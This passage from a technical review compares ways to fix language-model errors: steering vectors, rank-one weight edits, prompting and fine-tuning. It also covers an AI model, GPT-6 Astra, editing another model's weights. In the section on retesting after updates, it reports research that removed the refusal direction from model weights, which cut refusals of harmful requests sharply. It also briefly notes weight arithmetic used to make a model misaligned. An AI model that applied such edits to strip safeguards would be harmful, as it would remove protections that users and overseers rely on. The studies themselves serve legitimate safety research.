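When steering is applied selectively, the disruption rate also depends on which decisions are counted. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* reports an intervention on Phi-3.5-mini that made 52 correct decisions wrong. This was 20% of the 264 decisions the model had got right, but 56% of the 93 of these that were exposed to the intervention.

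## Tests across models: variation, resistance and nonlinear effects

Most of the repairs described so far were tested on one or a few models, with questions that usually resembled the ones used to design the repair. They might fail on another model, on a question in a different format or when applied at a slightly different strength.

### Three methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models also work on others. They ran the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They rebuilt each method for each model, so the study doesn't test whether a vector made for one model works on another.

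The first method, DoLa, is supposed to make answers more factual. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen since then:

score of a token = log(final probability / probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while that of "London" stays at 0.4. The model would normally answer "London", but DoLa gives "London" a score of log 1 = 0 and "Paris" a score of log 3 ≈ 1.1. Like CORAL, DoLa adjusts the output and does not change the activations.

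Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after applying DoLa, on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, where the model must pick the accurate continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
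| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only the original Llama improved clearly on both tests, and it was the only model family for which the DoLa paper had reported results. The losses are stronger evidence than they seem, because they occurred even with the best settings found in a search.

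Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In several models, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low until they rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one then gives little indication of which answer is right.

The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to one layer. A task vector is one layer's activation on a prompt with examples, and it replaces that layer's activation on a prompt without examples. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which the vector exceeded a given fraction of the accuracy achieved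 with five examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The results in the "best settings" row are optimistic because the search tried eight choices for the number of heads, eight strengths and every layer (2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model) and scored each combination on only 50 word pairs. Even with the best settings, the vector failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs.

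The function vector method relies on a few heads carrying most of the information about a task. That held for some tasks, but when one Mistral model was tested on naming capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Both methods also depend on at least one layer responding to the vector, and in some models none did. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion or more parameters. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, explained the differences between models, and found no pattern.

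The vectors supply a task instead of fixing an error, so these percentages aren't correction rates. But many repairs rely on similar assumptions. For example, strengthening a few reliable attention heads, as Rai and colleagues did, can't help much in a model that spreads the same computation over hundreds of heads.

Moving a finished vector between closely related models is more promising. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes taking vectors that improve performance in mathematics and swapping them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model. In most cases, the recipient got a substantial part of the gain its own vectors would have given. This works only when the models have the same layers and activation size.

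### Resistance to steering

A model may also recover from an edit while it is still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tried to push five models off topic by boosting an SAE feature unrelated to the question while the models explained everyday and mathematical subjects. In one case, they boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained probability. The model began by describing probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the boost was still on.

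Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart its answer. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough, because when McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test.

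It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something else inside the model.

To look for internal causes, the researchers compared replies paired with their own questions to replies paired with other questions, and found 26 SAE features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of replies with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of 25%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activity were zeroed instead, the recovery rate was 4.2%, within sampling error of the original 3.8%. The 26 features therefore contribute to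 repeated attempts, but most replies with several attempts still occurred without them.

The 3.8% figure does not estimate how often a model will undo a useful repair. The injected features were unrelated to the question, and the researchers made them strong enough that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. A good repair produces no off-topic text for the model to correct. The count also includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any silent recoveries.

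Resistance could still interfere with a repair in two ways. An edit that is too strong may produce odd text that triggers a restart, or a model that reasons at length may later contradict the repaired answer and return to its original error. McKenzie and colleagues tested neither, but both are easy to check by counting restarts in repaired replies and seeing which answer comes last. Restarts also depend on the prompt. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of replies with several attempts to 31.7%.

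### One vector, four tasks

The imaginary model that confused decimals with verse numbers was linear. Adding an amount α to its "quantity" feature changed the lead of the right answer by a fixed amount per unit:

lead = −0.4 + 2·α

Any α above 0.2 corrects the error, and a larger α only makes the correct answer more secure. People who steer real models often reason the same way. They assume that increasing the strength produces more of the same effect, and that adding two vectors adds their effects.

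In November, Hewitt (2026) published counterexamples to both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the first experiment, multiplying the same vector by four different strengths steers a model towards four different tasks, with only one task at each strength. In the second, two vectors each steer well towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

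Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often ordinary vectors behave the same way. Hewitt anticipates this objection and argues that nobody has given a good reason to regard average differences or SAE directions as more natural than trained vectors. This is a fair reply, but someone choosing a repair still needs to know how common the problem is.

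#### Choosing a strength

If one direction can have different effects at different strengths, an edit that works at strengths 2 and 4 may fail at 3. Weakening a harmful edit also won't necessarily produce a milder form of the same harm.

Steering vectors can also have uneven effects without being designed to. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns among five traits. For two traits, the effect grew with steering strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For another two, stronger steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it. For the fifth, eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse and high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour.

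A much larger test suggests that success usually rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Weak steering failed to produce the concept, and strong steering stopped the model from answering coherently. The strengths that worked differed between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. With the same method, they could also differ more than twentyfold between models.

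Overall success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. These figures appear to average over all the strengths tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would succeed more often.

#### Combining repairs

Two repairs can interfere even in a linear model. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. At equal lengths, adding the first pair gives each tone 0.55 times its intended strength, and adding the second gives each 1.46 times. If the lengths differ, the longer vector can dominate the sum.

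Anyone can calculate this kind of interference from the vectors in advance and adjust the strengths. Hewitt's second experiment is more troubling because the individual effects of the two vectors give no warning of what their sum will do. The only way to find out is to run the combination and measure

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

An interaction near zero means that the combined effect of the repairs is close to the sum of their separate effects. If a fixed set of repairs is always on, testing the full set is enough. If each repair switches on only when a detector triggers it, many combinations can occur: 31 for five repairs and 1,023 for ten. A few repairs that cover many errors are therefore much easier to check than a large collection of narrow ones.

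### Variation between inputs

Steering can improve a model's answers on average while pushing many of them the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's attitudes and personality. They added average-difference vectors at seven strengths and recorded how the score of the intended answer changed relative to the other answer. In several sets, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

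*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same on 36 sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering pushed about a third of all questions in the wrong direction, and the share in individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%. Such a push doesn't change the answer if the original lead is large enough, but it is one source of disruptions. These pushes also show that a vector with a positive average effect isn't acting on a single cause that all the questions share.

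Some of the variation comes from the letter assigned to the intended answer rather than from the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues made A the intended answer in half of the training questions and B in the other half, which should have removed any bias towards a letter. The vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between sets of questions.

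Another part of the variation may remain even with a better vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction to a concept taking different forms in different contexts. A single vector can only represent the average of these forms. Removing the least consistent prompt before computing the vector made almost no difference.

Steering also tends to weaken when the surrounding instructions change. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with ordinary prompts, then applied them when the system prompt or the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with ordinary prompts mostly kept working, but their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the ordinary and altered prompts. This is a drawback for repairs, which are meant to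 produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

### Predicting whether a direction will work

It would save a lot of testing if the activations showed in advance which vectors will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried several measures on six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

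ratio = (distance between the two group averages)² / (variance within group 1 + variance within group 2)

The ratio is high when activations for answers with the behaviour are far from those for answers without it, and each group is compact. Its correlation with the steering effect was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in effect. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was also high when the average difference between the groups pointed close to that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the right direction.

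By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. It seems to have measured separation without dividing by the spread within each group, and it graded written replies instead of the scores of two options. Either difference could explain the conflict. If the second one does, the ratio of separation to spread may be little help for repairs to longer answers.

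A vector that separates texts well can still push the output in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found attention heads whose average-difference vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well, but adding the vector consistently reduced the concept in the output. These inverted vectors occurred in all three of the models they tested. They can identify such vectors without generating any text, by steering one head and measuring the effect on later heads that also detect the concept. If those heads respond as though the concept were absent, the vector's sign needs to be reversed. Reversing the signs improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

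In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicted steering effects for single-word answers by measuring how often the logit lens already gives the right answer at each layer. Across 24 carefully matched types of question, the highest value of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Values from a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted the effect in one with 8 billion almost as well, so screening with a smaller model may be possible.

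But across five less uniform types of question, the correlation was only 0.18, which could be due to chance. Real errors are unlikely to come in carefully matched types. *Steerable but Not Decodable* also found vectors that worked where the lens rarely showed the answer, so a low lens reading isn't a good reason to abandon a repair.

Once steering had begun, Fan and colleagues compared steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong in the full reply. The average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.72 for concepts the predictor hadn't seen. Using the predictor to decide which strengths to try first achieved about 98% of the success of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. However, the search stops when a judge accepts a reply. Checking a reply for emojis is easy, but a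 judge would need the correct answer to recognise a corrected fact.

None of these measures predicts how many correct answers a repair will turn wrong. Liu's specificity ratio was meant to predict this kind of harm, but it is based on only two behaviours. For now, predictions can help researchers decide which repairs to test first, but they can't replace testing.

### The checks a repair should pass

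A repair needs to be tested on new inputs, and on enough of them to detect rare damage. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a repair corrects 20% of its errors. Spoiling about 1% of the right answers would cancel that gain. If a test finds no spoiled answers among n right ones, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 right answers with none spoiled, so ten or twenty successful examples are far too few.

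Tests of a repair should include strengths above and below the chosen one. A repair that works over a wide range of strengths is safer than one that works only at a single value, which the search may have found by chance. Repairs that will run together should also be tested together.

Testing a repaired model on other tasks can reveal whether the repair damaged its other abilities. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends using small versions of popular benchmarks, along with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts good ordinary text. Both tests take little enough compute to repeat for every candidate repair.

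The prompt format should also vary, since the error in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 appeared with some question layouts but not others. For multiple-choice questions, this includes changing the order of the options and reporting results for each letter separately.

Finally, a repair needs to be tested again after every update to the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. When they then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, the refusal rate rose to 61%, even though only about 0.1% of the replies in that data were refusals. A different kind of training, which used other data and a reward model, left the rate at 7%. The effect of another edit, which made replies shorter, lasted through the first kind of training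 in three models but mostly or completely disappeared in the other two.

In every case, further training had reversed less than 1% of the weight edit. The models had recovered the old behaviour through other changes, so inspecting the edit would have suggested that nothing had changed. Glass and colleagues therefore advise retesting the behaviour after further training.

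## Steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

A repair that passes all these checks can still be a poor choice, because a sentence in the prompt or a few minutes of training might have fixed the same error. No single method has won every comparison so far. Steering beat worked examples in the prompt at restoring types, and DuoSteer beat both prompting and fine-tuning on secure code, on average. CorrSteer only matched fine-tuning on MMLU, and on the medical exam questions a majority vote improved results more than any fixed vector. Each comparison covered a narrow set of tasks.

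### Getting baseball into a poem

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, compares the methods on a wide range of concepts, but it measures something simpler than correction. The model receives an ordinary request, such as to write a poem, and the method has to make it bring in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model then judges whether the reply includes the concept naturally, whether it does what the request asked, and whether it is fluent. Each gets 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

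score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A fluent poem with no baseball in it gets 0, 2 and 2 and therefore scores 0, although the arithmetic mean is 1.33. A page that only repeats the word "baseball" also scores 0. So a method gets credit only at strengths high enough to produce the concept and low enough to leave the writing intact.

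Prompting worked best, ahead of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and far ahead of steering with SAE features. The prompt was an instruction to mention baseball in every reply, which another language model wrote and which was placed before the request.

This isn't very surprising, since developers train these models to follow written instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can therefore seem unfair to other methods. That matters to someone studying SAEs, but not to someone choosing a remedy, who benefits from that training without having to do it.

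The SAE features may have done badly because of how the benchmark picked and used them. It picked them using labels that a language model had written after looking at the texts that activate each feature, and such labels can fail to predict a feature's effect on the output. For example, Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias. The benchmark also used the same steering strength for every feature.

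In their May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen changed both. They took posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher, despite the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

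The tie with LoRA is also uncertain, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark and its original concepts, while the features had the advantage of short, simple tags. Prompting did clearly better with these tags than with the old labels, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also kept only the best matches between features and tags, so it didn't test steering towards concepts that the SAE represents badly, which someone repairing an error may need to do.

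The result for the concept score alone is more convincing. Feature steering nearly matched prompting on this score, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and from following the request. Steering can bring in the concept, but it harms the rest of the reply more than prompting does. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production.

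Some scores may be too high or too low. The judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to replies that were plainly about the right topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

### From adding concepts to correcting errors

None of this measures a correction rate or a disruption rate, because a poem about baseball has no right answer. The setting also favors prompting, because the instruction "Mention baseball" contains everything the model needs to know. Prompting often lacks this advantage when a model makes a mistake, since "Give the right answer" adds almost no information and anyone who could write a more helpful instruction may already know the answer.

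AxBench is most relevant where a user can describe the desired change without knowing the answer to each question, as with refusing harmful requests, avoiding a dangerous function or reading numbers as decimals. In these cases it makes sense to try a prompt first, though it may not be enough. On Phi-3 Mini, the safety prompt reduced accuracy much less than steering did, but the model also refused fewer harmful prompts.

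The blogger Goedecke predicts that prompts can reproduce most of the gains from steering more efficiently, and that training can reproduce the ambitious ones. This is roughly consistent with AxBench, but it fits DuoSteer's results less well. There, hints in the prompt reduced the weaknesses almost as much as steering did but left far fewer programs working.

### When a weight edit is a form of steering

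Steering and weight editing differ in how long they last, but they can have exactly the same effect on the activations. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. If W is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, and a is the list of the neurons' activations at one token, then the block adds W·a to the stream.

Now change W by adding d·sᵀ, where d is a direction in the residual stream and s has one number for each neuron. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because every column of W changes by some multiple of the same vector d. The block's output becomes

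(W + d·sᵀ)·a = W·a + (s·a)·d

The block adds everything it added before, plus the direction d multiplied by the number s·a. This steers along d with a strength that depends on which neurons are active. The vector s determines how much each neuron contributes to that strength.

Several of the operations from the beginning of this report are special cases of this edit. If d has length 1 and s = −Wᵀ·d, then s·a cancels whatever the block would have added along d, so the edit ablates d within that block. Other blocks can still write along d, so removing the direction from the whole stream requires editing all of them. If s instead picks out a neuron that fires at nearly the same level on every token, s·a is nearly constant and the edit amounts to adding a fixed vector.

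A rank-one edit can't reproduce every kind of steering. Because s·a is a weighted sum, it can't include a threshold, such as the rule in *The Assistant Axis* that changes activations only when they fall below a minimum. Applying a weight edit to only some requests also requires keeping two versions of the model.

### GPT-6 Astra's repair of a looping model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) presents its method as a new way to repair a network. The team asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without any training. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen has a known tendency to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens.

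Astra could use Python to examine and change the weights, and it could run the model on up to 50 batches of texts or practice problems. It ended up changing 0.016% of the weights. These are the results in percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93.0 | 33.1 |

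Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the steps from the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that goes round in circles. The average difference between their activations gave it a "loop direction" d. It then looked at how far each neuron's vector w points along d, and subtracted a multiple of that part:

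new w = w − α·(d·w)·d

Setting α = 1 removes the neuron's push towards looping, and setting α = 6 reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. For example, a neuron that added 0.2 along d per unit of activation adds 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0 when α = 6.

This is a rank-one edit in which s is −α·(d·w) for each edited neuron and zero for the others. Astra tried several versions on layers 15 and 19, each on a fresh batch of training problems:

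| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last version was used as the final edit. Each neuron's vector has 1,024 entries, so 64 neurons in each of two layers have 131,072 weights in total. The random direction had very little effect, which is good evidence that the loop direction mattered.

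The two accuracies on MATH-500 also show that the edit corrected between 44% and 52% of the model's wrong answers. Before the edit, 92.1% of answers were wrong, and the edit raised accuracy by 40.2 points. The lower figure assumes that it broke none of the right answers, and the higher figure assumes that it broke all of them. The range is narrow only because the model had so few right answers to break. For the same reason, these scores are almost no help in estimating how many right answers the edit would break in a model that was working properly.

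The edit seems to have let the model use an ability that its looping had masked, and Takehi and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Astra had no comparable success with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's mathematics score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

#### Weight editing or steering?

Takehi and colleagues describe the result as "native" editing of weights, and predict that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu, Tianhao Wang and Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego disagree. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), they argue that Astra followed a standard steering recipe of collecting contrasting texts, computing a direction and pushing against it. They also note that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it.

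They are right about the computation. The equation above holds for every input, so the edited model behaves exactly like the original model with steering at two layers. But the weight edit is still a real edit, since Astra changed the weights and the repaired model runs in ordinary software with nothing added.

There is also disagreement about whether the repair required insight into the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the networks Astra understood by reading raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would. Honnibal grants that this is an achievement, and that models from a year or two earlier would have failed, but regards it as different from understanding a network by reading its weights.

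#### Finding the same repair without Astra

Barry's experiment bears on this more directly. Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours deciding which neurons to edit and how strongly, that is, choosing s. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which all the conditions are linear. It looks for the s with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

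- s·a ≤ −δ on tokens deep inside a loop, so that the edit pushes firmly away from looping
- |s·a| ≤ ε on tokens from productive reasoning, so that the edit leaves them nearly alone

No choice of s satisfies every condition, so the program penalizes violations. Keeping the sum of absolute values small makes most entries zero, so the program selects the neurons as well as the strengths. Barry then kept the eight most important neurons in each layer and solved the problem again. Each solution took about a minute.

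| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Changing an eighth as many weights gave about the same accuracy. For the last row, a simple repetition detector instead of a language model labelled Qwen's own reasoning as looping or productive, and Barry took the average difference between the two kinds of reasoning. The two conditions are also useful for other repairs, because they require a large effect where the error occurs and almost none elsewhere. Most of the steering vectors in the earlier experiments came from a procedure that required only the large effect.

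The San Diego group also kept Astra's direction but trained s as a "sensing vector" that determines how hard to push at each token, which they report made the edit more effective. They found that a direction from short invented texts works substantially better than one from Qwen's real output. In Barry's results, the direction from invented texts also did better on the two mathematics tests, but only by about four points, and it had no advantage on IFEval. The difference may be smaller there because the linear program chose new strengths to suit each direction, which could have made up for a poorer one.

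*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) provides a comparison with fine-tuning. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on Qwen's own correct solutions to practice problems. Fifty examples were enough, and training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 weights in random positions raised it only to 16.3%.

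The training also turned out to be a form of steering. It mainly changed one channel (a single entry in the list of activations) in each of the first three layers, the one whose value varies least from token to token. Editing such a channel adds almost the same vector at every token. When Syed instead added three fixed vectors to the unedited model, the accuracy matched that of an edit confined to those channels.

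The best edit depends on how long the model may think. The table uses Astra's settings and counts an answer only if it is both finished and correct:

| Edit | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Gradient, full strength | 39.5% | about 45.6% |
| Gradient, half strength | – | 46.7% |
| Astra's plus gradient, half strength | – | 62.2% |

Astra's edit lets the model reach an answer eventually, but seldom within 4,096 tokens. The gradient edit did better at every limit up to 16,384 tokens. Together, the two scored ten points more than Astra's edit alone at the highest limit and used half as many tokens. This gain is far too large to be chance, so the edits evidently don't just remove the same obstacle. It is also encouraging that these two repairs didn't interfere with each other, which is a general worry when combining repairs.

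#### A setting that does nearly as well

Qwen3.5-0.8B has its thinking mode off by default. In an independent re-run described in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with thinking off and the same token limit. Users could therefore have had most or all of Astra's gain by keeping the default setting. Only the combined edit clearly scores above that range.

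The edit still has value as an experiment. It corrected a real fault in thinking mode, and the result held up when Barry and Syed ran the same edited model and measured scores of 50.9% and 52.1%. But it is a poor argument for choosing weight editing over simpler remedies. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original post did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing the settings for choosing tokens.

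It is also unclear how reliably Astra would find such a repair again. Maier notes that Astra made only one attempt at each batch limit, and that allowing more batches didn't always help. With a limit of 25, the edited model scored just 14.1% on MATH-500. On IFEval it scored 39.9%, below the 49.0% reached with a limit of 10.

### Ways to make a repair permanent

A rank-one edit is one way to write a useful direction into the weights. *SALVE*, the method for image classifiers mentioned earlier, instead uses SAE features to decide which of the final layer's weights to rescale, which is a permanent version of scaling a feature. The final layer is convenient because there are no later layers to compensate for the change or be disrupted by it. A language model's faults often arise in much earlier layers, so an approach that works on classifiers may not work on language models.

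*RESCUE* (September 2026) uses the internal analysis only to decide where to make the change. It finds a circuit related to the error and fine-tunes only that circuit. Training can then find a change that nobody would have worked out by hand. Syed's experiment supports this targeted approach, since a few well-chosen weights were enough and randomly chosen ones were not. But even a small change can do harm, as the five extra attention heads in GPT-2 Medium showed.

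A third method needs no analysis of activations or circuits. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on small datasets, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite. They subtract one set of weight changes from the other and add a multiple k of the result to the original model:

new W = W + k·(W₁ − W₂)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned from the style or subject of the training data, just as an average difference between activations cancels what both groups of texts share. Unlike the edit to Qwen, this method can change every layer in many directions at once.

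Researchers have used weight arithmetic to reduce sycophancy and, as a test, to make a model misaligned. Before it began to damage the model's general abilities, it often carried over to new kinds of prompt better than activation steering did. This is a considerable advantage because steering vectors tend to weaken when the surrounding instructions change. Weight arithmetic requires two rounds of fine-tuning, each with its own dataset. The experiments concerned behaviour, so they leave open whether the method would correct factual errors any better.

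### The remedies side by side

The table compares the four main remedies. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they show what each remedy can do but can't be used to rank them.

| | Prompting | Steering | Rank-one weight edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input | Activations during every run | Weights, plus activations to choose the edit | Weights and gradients |
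| Data | None, or a few worked examples | From a few contrasting texts to thousands of graded answers | Four pairs of texts and some practice problems for Qwen | 50 examples for Qwen, often thousands |
| Running cost | Extra tokens in each request | Small for a fixed vector, larger with an SAE | None | None |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Switch it off | Subtract the edit | Restore the old weights |
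| Can it add knowledge? | Yes, if the text contains it | Only if the vector contains it | In principle | Yes |
| Side effects | Security hints cut the share of working programs by 17.6 points | Broke 2.5% of right answers on MMLU, 15% on Python problems | Hardly tested, since Qwen had few right answers to lose | Broke 15% of right answers on MMLU |
| Evidence of correction | Security hints cut weaknesses by 25 points | Corrected 10% of errors on MMLU, 4% on Python problems, 50–60% of TypeScript type errors | Corrected 44–52% of Qwen's errors on MATH-500 | Corrected 24% of errors on MMLU |

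A rank-one edit can store a fact about a person, such as their birthplace, if s responds only to the neurons that are active when that person is mentioned and d promotes the right birthplace. Someone has to know the fact first and find an s that doesn't respond to anybody else. Astra's edit didn't store a fact in this way.

Many users lack the access that most of these methods require. People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface can usually change only the prompt, though they can sometimes pay for fine-tuning. They can also sample several answers and take the most common one, but this multiplies the running cost. Steering is mainly available to people who run an open model themselves and to companies that own closed models.

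One practical advantage of steering over both kinds of weight change is that its strength can vary from one request to the next. An operator could apply a repair only to questions about decimals, or weaken it in response to complaints, without storing another copy of the model. This is only useful with a good detector, and the detectors in the code and medical trials were not good enough.

### Use in products

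There is little public evidence that companies use feature steering to correct errors in products. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered an interface for steering with SAE features but had withdrawn it by February 2026. One of the few commercial services of this kind is therefore no longer available to test, though the withdrawal doesn't prove that the method failed.

Steerling-8B, the model in the triage trial, comes with named concepts that users can overwrite, but any claim that overwriting them makes its answers more reliable needs separate evidence. In the trial, overwriting them made the model miss more hazards it had previously caught than it recovered. Vendors' demonstrations, like AxBench, tend to show that a feature changes the output. A customer with a wrong answer to fix would also need to see correction and disruption rates.

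Steering may be more likely to gain regular users on open models, since anyone can change their activations. Goedecke wonders whether tools built for a single model, such as DwarfStar 4, will eventually include libraries of features to boost, but is not optimistic about steering overall. Users of such a library wouldn't have to find features themselves, but they would still have to test them, because a feature's effect depends on the steering strength, the prompt and the other repairs that are running.
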